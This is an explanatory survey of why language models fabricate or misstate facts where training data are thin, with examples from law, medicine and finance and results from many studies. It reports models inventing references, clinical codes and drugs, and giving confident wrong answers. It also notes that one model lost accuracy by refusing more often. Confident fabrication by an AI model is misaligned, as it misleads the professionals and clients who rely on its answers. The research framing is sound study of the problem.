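# How generative models behave where training data are thin: law, medicine and finance

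## What it means for a model to reach the limits of its training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities learned from an enormous collection of documents. Those documents cover some subjects thousands of times and others hardly at all. They repeat a famous Supreme Court judgment in many wordings but may contain a county court's ruling in a fence dispute once or never. Questions about the two cases look much alike, and models often answer both. The answer about the obscure ruling tends to have the expected format, with a case name, a date and a page number. Lawyers, doctors and financial analysts depend on such details, which is why errors in their fields have drawn so much study.

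Training-signal density is how often a fact or topic appeared in a model's training text, and in how many independent forms. Developers seldom disclose all of that text, so researchers usually estimate density from a proxy, such as the number of visits to a Wikipedia page.

### How facts enter a model and how they come out

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in passage after passage. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this task as density estimation, meaning that the base model approximates the distribution of the text it trained on. Nobody labels the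 statements in that text true or false, and the model is given only examples of fluent language (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025).

A model forms something like a table of facts during training, although nothing in the procedure sets one up. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. Learning went through three phases. The models first learned general statistics, such as which cities and employers occur and how often. Their performance then stalled at the level of an ideal predictor with no information about any individual, for a time almost proportional to the number of people in the data. Finally, the models learned to connect particular names with particular attributes. By then they had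 developed a mechanism for recall. An early attention layer (attention layers move information between positions in the text) gathers the parts of a name, the feed-forward layers behave much like a database in which the name is the key and the person's details are the value, and a late attention layer selects the detail needed to continue the sentence. The models began making overconfident predictions about people absent from the training data as soon as they acquired knowledge of individuals.

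A model learns a fact gradually and needs repeated exposure to retain it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to pretraining data and tracked their probabilities. Knowledge built up through many small updates, which faded unless the fact appeared again. The paper also describes work with synthetic data in which models could answer questions about a fact only if pretraining had presented it in several phrasings. For this reason, the definition of density counts both the independent versions of a fact and its total appearances. A hundred copies of one press release presumably teach a model less than a few dozen separately written reports.

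A model may also hold a fact that it fails to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call a fact *encoded* if the model can complete it more than half the time in a setting close to the original, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. They call it *known* only if the model correctly answers four differently posed questions about it, two of which run from the answer back to the subject. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of 2,150 Wikipedia facts but, without extra reasoning, failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rare facts were nearly as well encoded as popular ones but much harder to recall. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

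*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports bleaker results. For every model in that study, 67–93% of the facts tested were unknown in each language, and at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens that models spent on unknown facts preceded a wrong answer. The choice of facts may account for much of the disagreement, since Calderon and colleagues describe Wikipedia as a domain of relatively prominent facts and warn that their findings may not carry over to other text. A fence dispute in a county court is much more obscure than most of what Wikipedia covers. It is therefore unclear how many errors in specialised fields come from facts the model never stored and how many from facts it stored but cannot recall.

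The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, typically by further training on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better. It changes how the model behaves more than what facts it knows. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a model on a false statement, swapped in internal activations from a matching true one, and recorded where in the model the swap made it more inclined to judge the statement true. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the resulting maps before and after full post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, though post-training also created some new representations. The internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed much more. Abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting that one does not know, may work differently,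 so the experiment only hints at where a model's willingness to abstain comes from.

All of this describes closed-book answering, in which the model has only its parameters and the wording of the question to draw on. With retrieval, software first fetches documents, for example from the web or a database of judgments, and places them in the prompt, the text to which the model responds. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores these abilities separately. One test asks short questions closed-book, another gives the model a search tool, and a third supplies a document and tells the model to use only that. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% closed-book and 63.9% with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The tests use different questions, filtered for difficulty in different ways, so the gap between a model's two scores does not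 measure what search adds. Still, the scores show that a model's closed-book error rate is a poor guide to its performance with documents.

### Five situations at the boundary

The distribution boundary is the region where training text is too sparse for a model to recall content reliably, although the model can still reproduce its form. The nearest established term is "knowledge boundary". The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes what humans know and can express as a question and answer, what a model's parameters contain, and what tests have confirmed the model can answer. For law, medicine and finance, it helps to divide the region by why text is sparse, because the right response depends on the cause.

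A fact may be *rare* in the training data. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while a private citizen's, to use an example from Kalai and colleagues, may appear once, in an obituary. Models can recognise some rare facts that they can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the ability to confirm a correct answer always developed before the ability to produce it. They then questioned commercial models about S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Where coverage was thinnest, the models could neither recognise nor supply the right value. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could do both. The models never fully reached this last stage for lottery numbers in any year. An analyst may therefore get a more reliable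 reply by asking whether the S&P 500 closed at 1,132 on a given day than by asking for the closing price.

A fact may be absent from the training text. The model may still get it right if it follows from a pattern, as the spelling of an unfamiliar name does. If the fact is arbitrary, such as a person's birthday, the model can only guess, and it will guess a birthday correctly about once in 365 attempts. Without outside sources to consult, the model's only reliable response is then to decline to answer.

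Some facts are missing from training data because they are too recent. If a fact changes after the cutoff date, the training text contains only the old version. That version may be densely covered, so a model can be badly wrong about a new tax rate without any sign of thin data. Later training does not always fix this. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued training, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one, because nothing in the new text indicated that the old answer had lapsed. Statutes and clinical guidelines often change in the same way, with new text added and the old text not marked as lapsed.

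Models also have no training data on things that do not exist. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) asked models about invented entities with natural-sounding names, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. These are false-premise questions, which presuppose something untrue. Neither a nonexistent judgment nor a real one that the model never saw leaves any trace in its parameters, so a closed-book model has little basis for telling them apart. "I have no information about this case" is a sound reply to a question about either, but "There is no such case" is sound only if somebody has checked.

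Finally, a model may meet a *familiar rule in an unfamiliar case*. The training text may contain every sentence of a limitation statute many times, yet a question may combine the statute with facts that no document pairs with it. Kalai and colleagues class this as distribution shift, a mismatch between training examples and users' prompts, and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. They also warn that data problems do not explain every error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the related model R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. If the two had similar training data, as the comparison assumes, scarcity cannot explain the miscounting.

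### Dense and thin regions of the same field

In law, medicine and finance, training data are plentiful on some subjects and thin on others. Later judgments quote a landmark case, textbooks summarise it and newspapers retell it, so it appears in many wordings, while a trial-court ruling may exist only as a scan on a court's server. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes datasets in which common conditions dominate and notes that models often lack exposure to rare diseases. In finance, reporters and analysts write about the largest companies every day, but a company that has sold shares or bonds to the public and attracts little attention may have little written about it beyond its own filings.

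The amount of training data also varies within a single topic. Far more documents state the holding of a landmark case than its docket number. The usual adult dose of ibuprofen appears on thousands of pages, but the adjustment for a rare metabolic disorder appears on perhaps a handful. Even a giant company's accounts contain figures that hardly any other document repeats, such as a lease commitment in a note from 2009. An average score for "law" or "medicine" combines results on common and rare material. Examination questions favour standard material, so a model that does well on them may still fail on the obscure ruling that a practitioner needs.

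### What counts as a fabrication

Researchers use the word hallucination for several things. OpenAI means a confident answer that is not true. Kim and colleagues include any misleading medical content. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, follow a common division into *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict a source document, and *extrinsic* ones, which add material that the source does not contain. The added material may be true. Bang and colleagues keep both labels but define extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" can therefore mean different things in two papers.

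Fabrication is a narrower category, in which a model states an item, such as a case, code, reference or figure, that corresponds to nothing real. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates how this differs from contradicting a source. A model contradicts its source when it reads an article about the approval of an Ebola vaccine and reports a rejection, but it fabricates when it describes the extinction of "the Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed. The table compares fabrication with the errors most often confused with it; the drug and allergy examples come from Kim and colleagues.

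| Kind of error | What marks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The item corresponds to nothing real | Recommending "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist |
| Real source misdescribed | The source exists but does not contain what the answer attributes to it | Citing a genuine trial for a benefit it did not find |
| Outdated rule | The statement used to be correct | Quoting last year's tax threshold as current |
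| Faulty inference or calculation | The inputs are right and the step from them is wrong | Correct revenue and costs, wrong profit margin |
| Contradiction of a supplied document | The prompt contains the opposite | Prescribing amoxicillin when the notes record a severe penicillin allergy |
| Omission | Every statement is true but something necessary is missing | Listing a drug's interactions without the dangerous one |

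Researchers disagree about whether a model that states an outdated rule is hallucinating. Bang and colleagues argue that an answer which matches the training data is not a hallucination, even if the world has since changed. Their example is a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. OpenAI's definition would count that answer as a hallucination. The distinction makes no difference to a client who relies on a repealed statute, but it matters to someone trying to fix the system. A model trained to abstain when it lacks information will still repeat an outdated rule that its training text states clearly, so the remedy is to give it newer documents.

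A single answer can contain more than one kind of error. Suppose a model cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision on police questioning of suspects in custody, as requiring warnings at every routine traffic stop. The case is real, so the citation will pass a check that only looks it up, but the model has misdescribed the holding, which does not extend that far. If the answer also quotes a sentence that does not appear in the opinion, it combines a fabricated quotation with a genuine citation. A model that cites *Roe v. Wade* as current law makes a different mistake. It may describe the holding accurately but miss that the Supreme Court overruled the case in 2022.

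Kim and colleagues give a medical example that is hard to classify. A clinical note records that a patient denies any edema, or swelling, and a model's summary lists leg swelling among the symptoms she denied. They mark this as a hallucination because edema can affect any part of the body. But a patient who denies any swelling also denies swelling in the legs, so the summary neither contradicts the note nor fabricates anything. If the summary has a fault, it is leaving out that she denied swelling elsewhere. They describe the protocol cited in another example, "2023 HPC guidelines", as nonexistent or outdated. Those are two errors with different causes, and only a search for the guideline can settle which one occurred.

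In finance, suppose a small company reports operating cash flow of $58.0 million and capital expenditure of $16.8 million, and a model gives its free cash flow as $41.2 million. That number does not appear in the filing, but it is a correct derivation because subtracting capital expenditure from operating cash flow produces it. If the model had used the same inputs and written $43.2 million, it would have made an arithmetic error. A figure of $29.7 million that matches neither the filing nor any sensible combination of its entries would be a fabrication, unless it was the previous year's figure, in which case the model would have given a real number for the wrong year. A grader who sees only the final number cannot tell these cases apart.

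### One set of answers, three error rates

Graders who agree on which answers are wrong must still choose a denominator for the error rate. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *w* the number of wrong ones and *d* the number of questions the model declined. The error rate can be *w*/(*c* + *w* + *d*), over all questions; *w*/(*c* + *w*), over the questions attempted; or *w*/(*w* + *d*), over the questions not answered correctly. Here are three invented models, each given the same 100 questions.

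| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| B | 65 | 28 | 7 | 28% | 30% | 80% |
| C | 10 | 20 | 70 | 20% | 67% | 22% |

Model C has the lowest error rate over all questions and the highest over questions attempted. Model B answers the most questions correctly, but when it lacks the right answer, it nearly always gives a wrong one. The error rate over all questions measures how often a user who asks a question gets a false answer. The rate over questions attempted measures how often an answer is wrong once the model has given one. The rate over questions not answered correctly measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports this last rate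 as the hallucination rate.

Published error rates differ just as sharply depending on which questions are counted. On short Wikipedia questions, Bang and colleagues report similar hallucination rates among attempted answers, 48% for Llama 3.1 8B and 45% for GPT-4o, but Llama declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. Of all the questions, Llama therefore answered about 8% wrong and 9% correctly, while GPT-4o answered about 43% wrong and 53% correctly. Among the questions each model did not answer correctly, wrong answers made up about 9% for Llama and 91% for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own comparison on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini gave 24% right answers and 75% wrong ones, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22% and 26% and abstained on the remaining 52%, so a ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first despite its much higher error rate.

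## How the amount of training text relates to what a model gets right

Models answer questions more accurately about subjects that appear often in their training text. In some experiments, the number of documents or publications on a subject predicts a model's score, while in others the relationship nearly disappears. Part of the disagreement comes from the proxies researchers use for how much the training text covers a subject. Even when that text is public, researchers need an automatic way to decide which of many millions of documents state a particular fact.

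### Proxies for density

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses a fairly direct proxy for how much training text covers a fact. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, it counts the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, since a document that names both probably says how they are connected. The researchers searched 2.1 terabytes of text with software that recognises names under different spellings. The count is rough. When they read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained the answer, 27% contained something relevant and the rest were no help. The method also counts copies of a page separately unless they have already been removed, so it is a better measure of how often a fact appears than of how many independent forms it appears in.

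Counting the documents that mention one of the two names, the question's subject or its answer, is easier than counting those that mention both, but much less informative. Among questions for which fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number mentioning the subject alone, or the answer alone, did not correlate with accuracy. This matters in specialised fields, where a large bank may appear in a million documents but few of them may give its lease commitments for 2009.

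Most researchers can't search the training text at all and rely on something further removed.

| Proxy | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents naming both the question's and the answer's entities | How often training text brings the two together | Whether the document states the fact, and whether it copies another |
| Page views or votes | How many people take an interest in a subject | How much text exists about it, and which details that text gives |
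| Facts or works recorded for an entity | How much a database holds on it | How often ordinary text repeats each item |
| Scholarly works on a topic | The size of a literature | How often any one work in it is cited or described |
| Frequency in working documents, such as hospital notes | How often practitioners use a term | Whether a model ever trained on such documents |
| Exact word sequences in the training text | How familiar the wording is | Paraphrases, and the fact that the words express |

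In law and finance, the level of a court or the size of a company often serves as a cruder stand-in.

What counts as rare depends on the proxy used. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) ranked subjects by popularity and split them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. When they ranked films by number of votes on IMDb, 99.9% fell into the least popular group. When they ranked entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, by number of recorded facts, 83% did.

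Kandpal and colleagues compared five public training sets and found that questions with many relevant documents in one tended to have many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. It is therefore reasonable to estimate how densely a private training set covers a topic by counting documents in a public one. The result also suggests that collecting more general web text mostly adds documents on topics that are already well covered.

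### Early evidence, and a test of cause

The largest BLOOM model, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions for which roughly 10 training documents named both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. It correctly answered more than 55% of questions with 10,000 such documents. Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and on a second set of questions.

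To check whether questions about rare things are simply harder, the researchers looked at how well people did on the same questions with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not confusing or badly worded. Without the page, people would presumably have struggled with them too.

The stronger evidence comes from training a model twice. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document that named both entities for any of those questions, which was about 30% of the collection, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many documents but barely changed on those with few, which the first model mostly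 got wrong already. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general, but this is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The experiment shows that a model loses the knowledge when all the relevant documents are removed, but it doesn't measure how accuracy changes as the number of documents about a fact rises from ten to a hundred, the range that matters most at the distribution boundary.

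Sun and colleagues tested 16 models on about 18,000 questions, with instructions to reply "unsure" when not confident. The table shows the results for two of the models. The figures for declined answers and those in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Popularity of the subject | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | High | 40% | 23% | 36% | 37% |
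| GPT-4 | Middle | 33% | 20% | 47% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Low | 19% | 16% | 65% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | High | 16% | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | Middle | 13% | 33% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B | Low | 6% | 39% | 55% | 86% |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 both gave fewer correct answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones, but only Llama 2 gave more wrong answers. GPT-4 declined to answer so much more often that it gave fewer wrong answers. When it did answer, though, it was more likely to be wrong about an obscure subject than a popular one. Thin training data reliably reduces the number of correct answers, but whether it also increases the number of wrong ones depends on how readily the model abstains.

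Accuracy depended more on how popular the subject was than on how common the type of question was. When Sun and colleagues sorted the DBpedia questions by relation, from common ones such as birthplace to uncommon ones such as sister college, accuracy showed no consistent trend across models. They suggest that models understand an uncommon relation from its name, and that databases tend to record uncommon relations for famous subjects.

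### How much a model can store

A model has a finite number of parameters, so it can hold only so many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, with details drawn at random. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits, and a city drawn from 200 takes between 7 and 8. They then calculated how many bits a model must hold to predict these details as well as it did.

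The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. The 2-bit figure held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width. An exposure is one presentation of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large web crawl might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times.

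At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together. Real models hold less because few facts get 1,000 exposures and most training text contains little useful knowledge. In one experiment, the researchers added seven junk tokens for every useful one. The models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact had 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each had 1,000. Adding other text therefore hurts thinly covered facts most, and a model will learn a regulation much better from a hundred mentions in a small, clean collection than from the same number scattered through a web crawl.

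Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web address might precede a page, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned that the token marked text worth storing, although they were never told this in training.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised grew with the data until it levelled off, and that maximum gave the models' capacity. The two figures need not agree, because random strings test raw storage, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li tested facts that a model could also use to answer questions.

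A model can memorise only a small fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly a two-thousandth of that text. Text is repetitive, so the model loses much less than that ratio suggests, but it can't keep everything. Rare facts are the most likely to be lost, including those that appear only once. The share of the training data made up of facts that appear only once sets a statistical lower bound on a base model's errors.

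### Predicting recall from model size and topic

The storage experiments used invented people and small models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for a similar pattern in 38 real models, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad ones such as health and energy to narrow ones such as biometric voter registration. They used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarship, as a proxy for the density of training text. The models produced 8,913 references, which an automated service called SourceVerify checked against OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other indexes.

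Each reference received an authenticity score based on its title, identifier, authors, year and publication venue. A matching field raised the score, a contradicted field lowered it, and a missing field had no effect. For example, a reference to a real paper that gave the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier would score 0.60. A language model then scored the reference's relevance to the topic as 1 (relevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 0 (not relevant). Multiplying authenticity by relevance gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

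For the 16 models with a conventional design and a known size, the researchers fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the logarithm of *P* is 0.90, which contributes 1.34. OpenAlex lists about 1,200,000 works on climate change, so the logarithm of *S* for that topic is 6.08, which contributes 2.80. Subtracting 5.19 from the sum leaves −1.06, which the sigmoid turns into a quality of 0.26. The narrowest topic, preventing school dropout in rural areas, has 32 works.

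| Model size | Climate change (*S* = 1,200,000) | Rural dropout prevention (*S* = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

According to the coefficients, having ten times as many works on a topic raises the predicted quality score about as much as doubling the size of the model. To reach a predicted score of 0.5, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 220,000 works on a topic, and one with 405 billion needs about 800. A model with 8 billion parameters would need more than 200 million, far more than any of the 24 topics has.

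The formula accounts for 60% of the variation between scores. Model size alone explains 42%, and adding the topic explains another 18%. Much of the rest seems to come from differences in training. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averaged 0.32, while the Qwen3 model of the same size, with its reasoning mode off, averaged only 0.05.

Smith and colleagues describe three regimes along the curve. At the bottom, models fill in a template. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of the model's nine political science references were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy*, each with a different year. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. In the steep middle of the curve, models often recall a real paper but get some of its details wrong. At the top, improvement slows. Claude Opus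 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85. At this level, invented references may no longer be the main problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.92 for authenticity alone, so it lost more of its score to off-topic references than to inauthentic ones.

The accuracy of references changes gradually. A verification service fully verified 72% of the references produced by the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and could not verify 13% at all. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 30% and 42%.

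Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with the idea that a model stores more facts than it has separate dimensions. The facts therefore overlap, and recalling one also brings up traces of others. In a space of *N* dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so a larger model has less interference. More frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and the model recalls a fact when its signal exceeds the interference. If signal and interference each follow a power law, the logarithm of their ratio becomes the formula's weighted sum of log *P* and log *S*. The researchers chose the sigmoid because it keeps the score between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that other curves could fit too. A good fit therefore only modestly supports this account of storage.

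The quality score is a composite and does not measure the rate of fabrication. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the references were perfect and half invented, or that all were real but each was half wrong. The number of works on a topic is also an imperfect proxy for how often training text discusses them, because it also reflects how many acceptable answers exist. A model asked for ten papers on climate change can choose famous ones from more than a million, while a model asked about rural dropout prevention has only a few dozen to choose from, plus any related work the judge accepts. This difference may explain some of the gap between broad and narrow topics.

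Citation counts avoid part of this problem because they concern individual works. Among the references that models recalled correctly, the median work had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, larger ones consistently recalled works with fewer citations than smaller ones did. This would be expected if larger models need fewer mentions of a work to remember it.

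The study is correlational, because the researchers had no access to any model's training text and could not vary how much of it concerned a topic. One of the researchers, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify, the reference-checking service. The other four compared the service's ratings with those of human reviewers, leaving out Smith's, and found that they agreed 94% of the time. The service never passed a fabricated reference as real, but it did mark some real papers as fabricated when the citation contained an error.

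Projections suggest that a model would have to be very large to know narrow topics as well as broad ones. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on rural dropout prevention. That is some 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.43 on the topic. The estimate is rough, since the rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, and moving the coefficient for model size by one standard error either way gives 18 to 66 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier projected that a BLOOM model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions. Such projections mainly show that making models larger is an inefficient way to improve their knowledge of obscure facts.

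Larger models still get more right, and newer training methods don't seem to make up for smaller size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest questions covered facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the specialty of a computer scientist with few citations. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the share answered correctly, and size explained 91% of the variation. Once Li allowed for size, newer models did no better than older ones among those released between September 2023 and June 2026, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. However, the levels of obscurity are not independent evidence of how much training text covers a fact. Li assigned questions to levels partly by which of six reference models could answer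 them, so a link between size and difficulty is built into the test.

Li's results also show why accuracy can understate what a model has stored. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of the questions and the later Opus 4.8 only 61.9%. Li attributes the fall largely to more frequent refusals. On the second-hardest level, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 16.5% to 46.4% when it reasoned before answering. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often store rare facts they fail to recall directly. But across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, the average gain over all levels was only 2.3 points.

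### Clinical codes that do not follow the pattern

In one medical task, frequency was almost no help in predicting when a model would invent an answer. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on SNOMED CT, an international catalogue that gives each clinical concept a numerical code (pneumonia is 233604007). The models supplied codes for the medical terms in 68 hospital discharge summaries, in some runs finding the terms themselves and in others working from a list.

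Without retrieval, between 11% and 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist in the catalogue's US edition. Counting each distinct code once raises the range to between 19% and 55%, because most of the nonexistent codes appeared only a few times each. Not all of them were made up, since GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a code from LOINC, a separate catalogue of laboratory tests, and occasionally it was the right LOINC code.

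Born and colleagues tested whether models invent codes more often for rare concepts. They counted how often each concept occurred in 100,000 discharge summaries and compared that count with how often the models, working from a list of terms, gave a nonexistent code for it. The correlation was −0.04, so models invented codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, but frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. The frequency of the exact wording in the note made no detectable difference. Models invented codes somewhat more often for more specific concepts, those deeper in the catalogue's hierarchy, with a correlation of 0.09.

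The most likely explanation is that hospital notes are a poor guide to what was in the models' training text. The terms for which the models most often gave nonexistent codes included MCV, MCH and RDW, abbreviations from routine blood counts. Hospital notes include them constantly, but a doctor who notes a patient's MCV has no reason to add its SNOMED code. A model can learn the code only from text that gives both the term and the code. Counting the term alone repeats the error that Kandpal and colleagues identified when they counted documents naming only one of two entities.

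Codes are also arbitrary. Nothing about pneumonia suggests 233604007, and a model that gets eight of the nine digits right still produces a wrong code. The final digit of every SNOMED code is a check digit calculated from the others, so an error in another digit usually makes the code invalid. When GPT-5.2 worked from a list, 38% of its distinct codes did not exist and 37% broke the catalogue's formatting rules, nearly always because the check digit was wrong. A short program could have caught almost all of the nonexistent codes without consulting the catalogue.

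The models probably saw most of the codes too few times to learn them. Lack of storage space is not a convincing explanation, because 400,000 nine-digit codes, at about 30 bits each, would take 12 million bits, less than a thousandth of what Allen-Zhu and Li estimate a 7-billion-parameter model can hold.

Born and colleagues may have missed part of the relationship because of how they measured it. They looked only at nonexistent codes, but a model can also give a real code for the wrong concept. When GPT-5.2 worked from a list, it gave the expected code for 30% of terms, a nonexistent code for 14%, and a real code that did not match the answer key for the remaining 56%. Rarity may well predict these mismatches even if it does not predict invented codes. They also don't mention taking logarithms of the counts, as the studies of trivia and references did. With raw counts, a few very common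 concepts can dominate a correlation. Finally, the prompt for this test required a code for every term and gave the model no way to say it didn't know, so the test could not show whether models would abstain on rare concepts.

Born and colleagues work for or with Emtelligent, which sells a competing system for assigning these codes, and they used that system to produce much of the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours their product. The bias does not affect the rates of nonexistent codes, because whether a code exists does not depend on the answer key. The accuracy figures are less reliable, since a model could lose credit for a sensible choice that the company's system would not have made.

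Retrieval almost eliminated the nonexistent codes. The model picked out the medical terms, software found the five catalogue entries closest in meaning to each term, and the model chose among them. With this method, GPT-5.2 produced no nonexistent codes, and each Claude model produced one. But the models scored only 19–23% on F1, a measure that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of expected labels it finds. They often chose real codes for the wrong concept, and they could not choose the right entry when it was not among the five.

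The F1 scores without retrieval are higher, at 44–61% when the models quoted each term along with its code, but they seem to count a correctly identified term even if the model gave it the wrong code. GPT-5.2 reached a precision of 72% on that measure, compared with the 30% of terms it coded correctly when it had the list. On a stricter measure, which compares the stretches of text that the model and the answer key assign to each concept, retrieval raised scores from 5–9% to 12–15%.

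### Counting words in the training text itself

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) studied two RedPajama models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose training text is public. They indexed the text's 1.3 trillion tokens so that they could look up how often any sequence of words in a question or an answer occurred there, and tested whether these counts helped to identify false answers.

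On general-knowledge questions, counts of the question's wording in the training text predicted whether the model's answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.6. This is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher question count than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor on all three sets of questions. Adding the counts and the probability of the question's wording to a simple classifier trained to spot false answers raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set and from 71.2% to 72.8% on another.

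On a third set, NQ-Open, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, but a plain cut-off on the model's confidence already reached 64%, and results varied by several points between runs. Some of the improvement came from catching replies that consisted only of "Q:", where the model had started copying the prompt's format instead of answering.

Word counts may predict a model's accuracy so poorly because they measure wording, and a model can learn a fact in one wording and answer a question phrased in another. Of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, 44% appeared nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens of training text, including some from ordinary phrases. A search for exact matches misses a fact that the training text states in different words. It can also return a high count for a question made up of common phrases, even if no document contains the answer.

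## The statistical argument that thin data must produce some false statements

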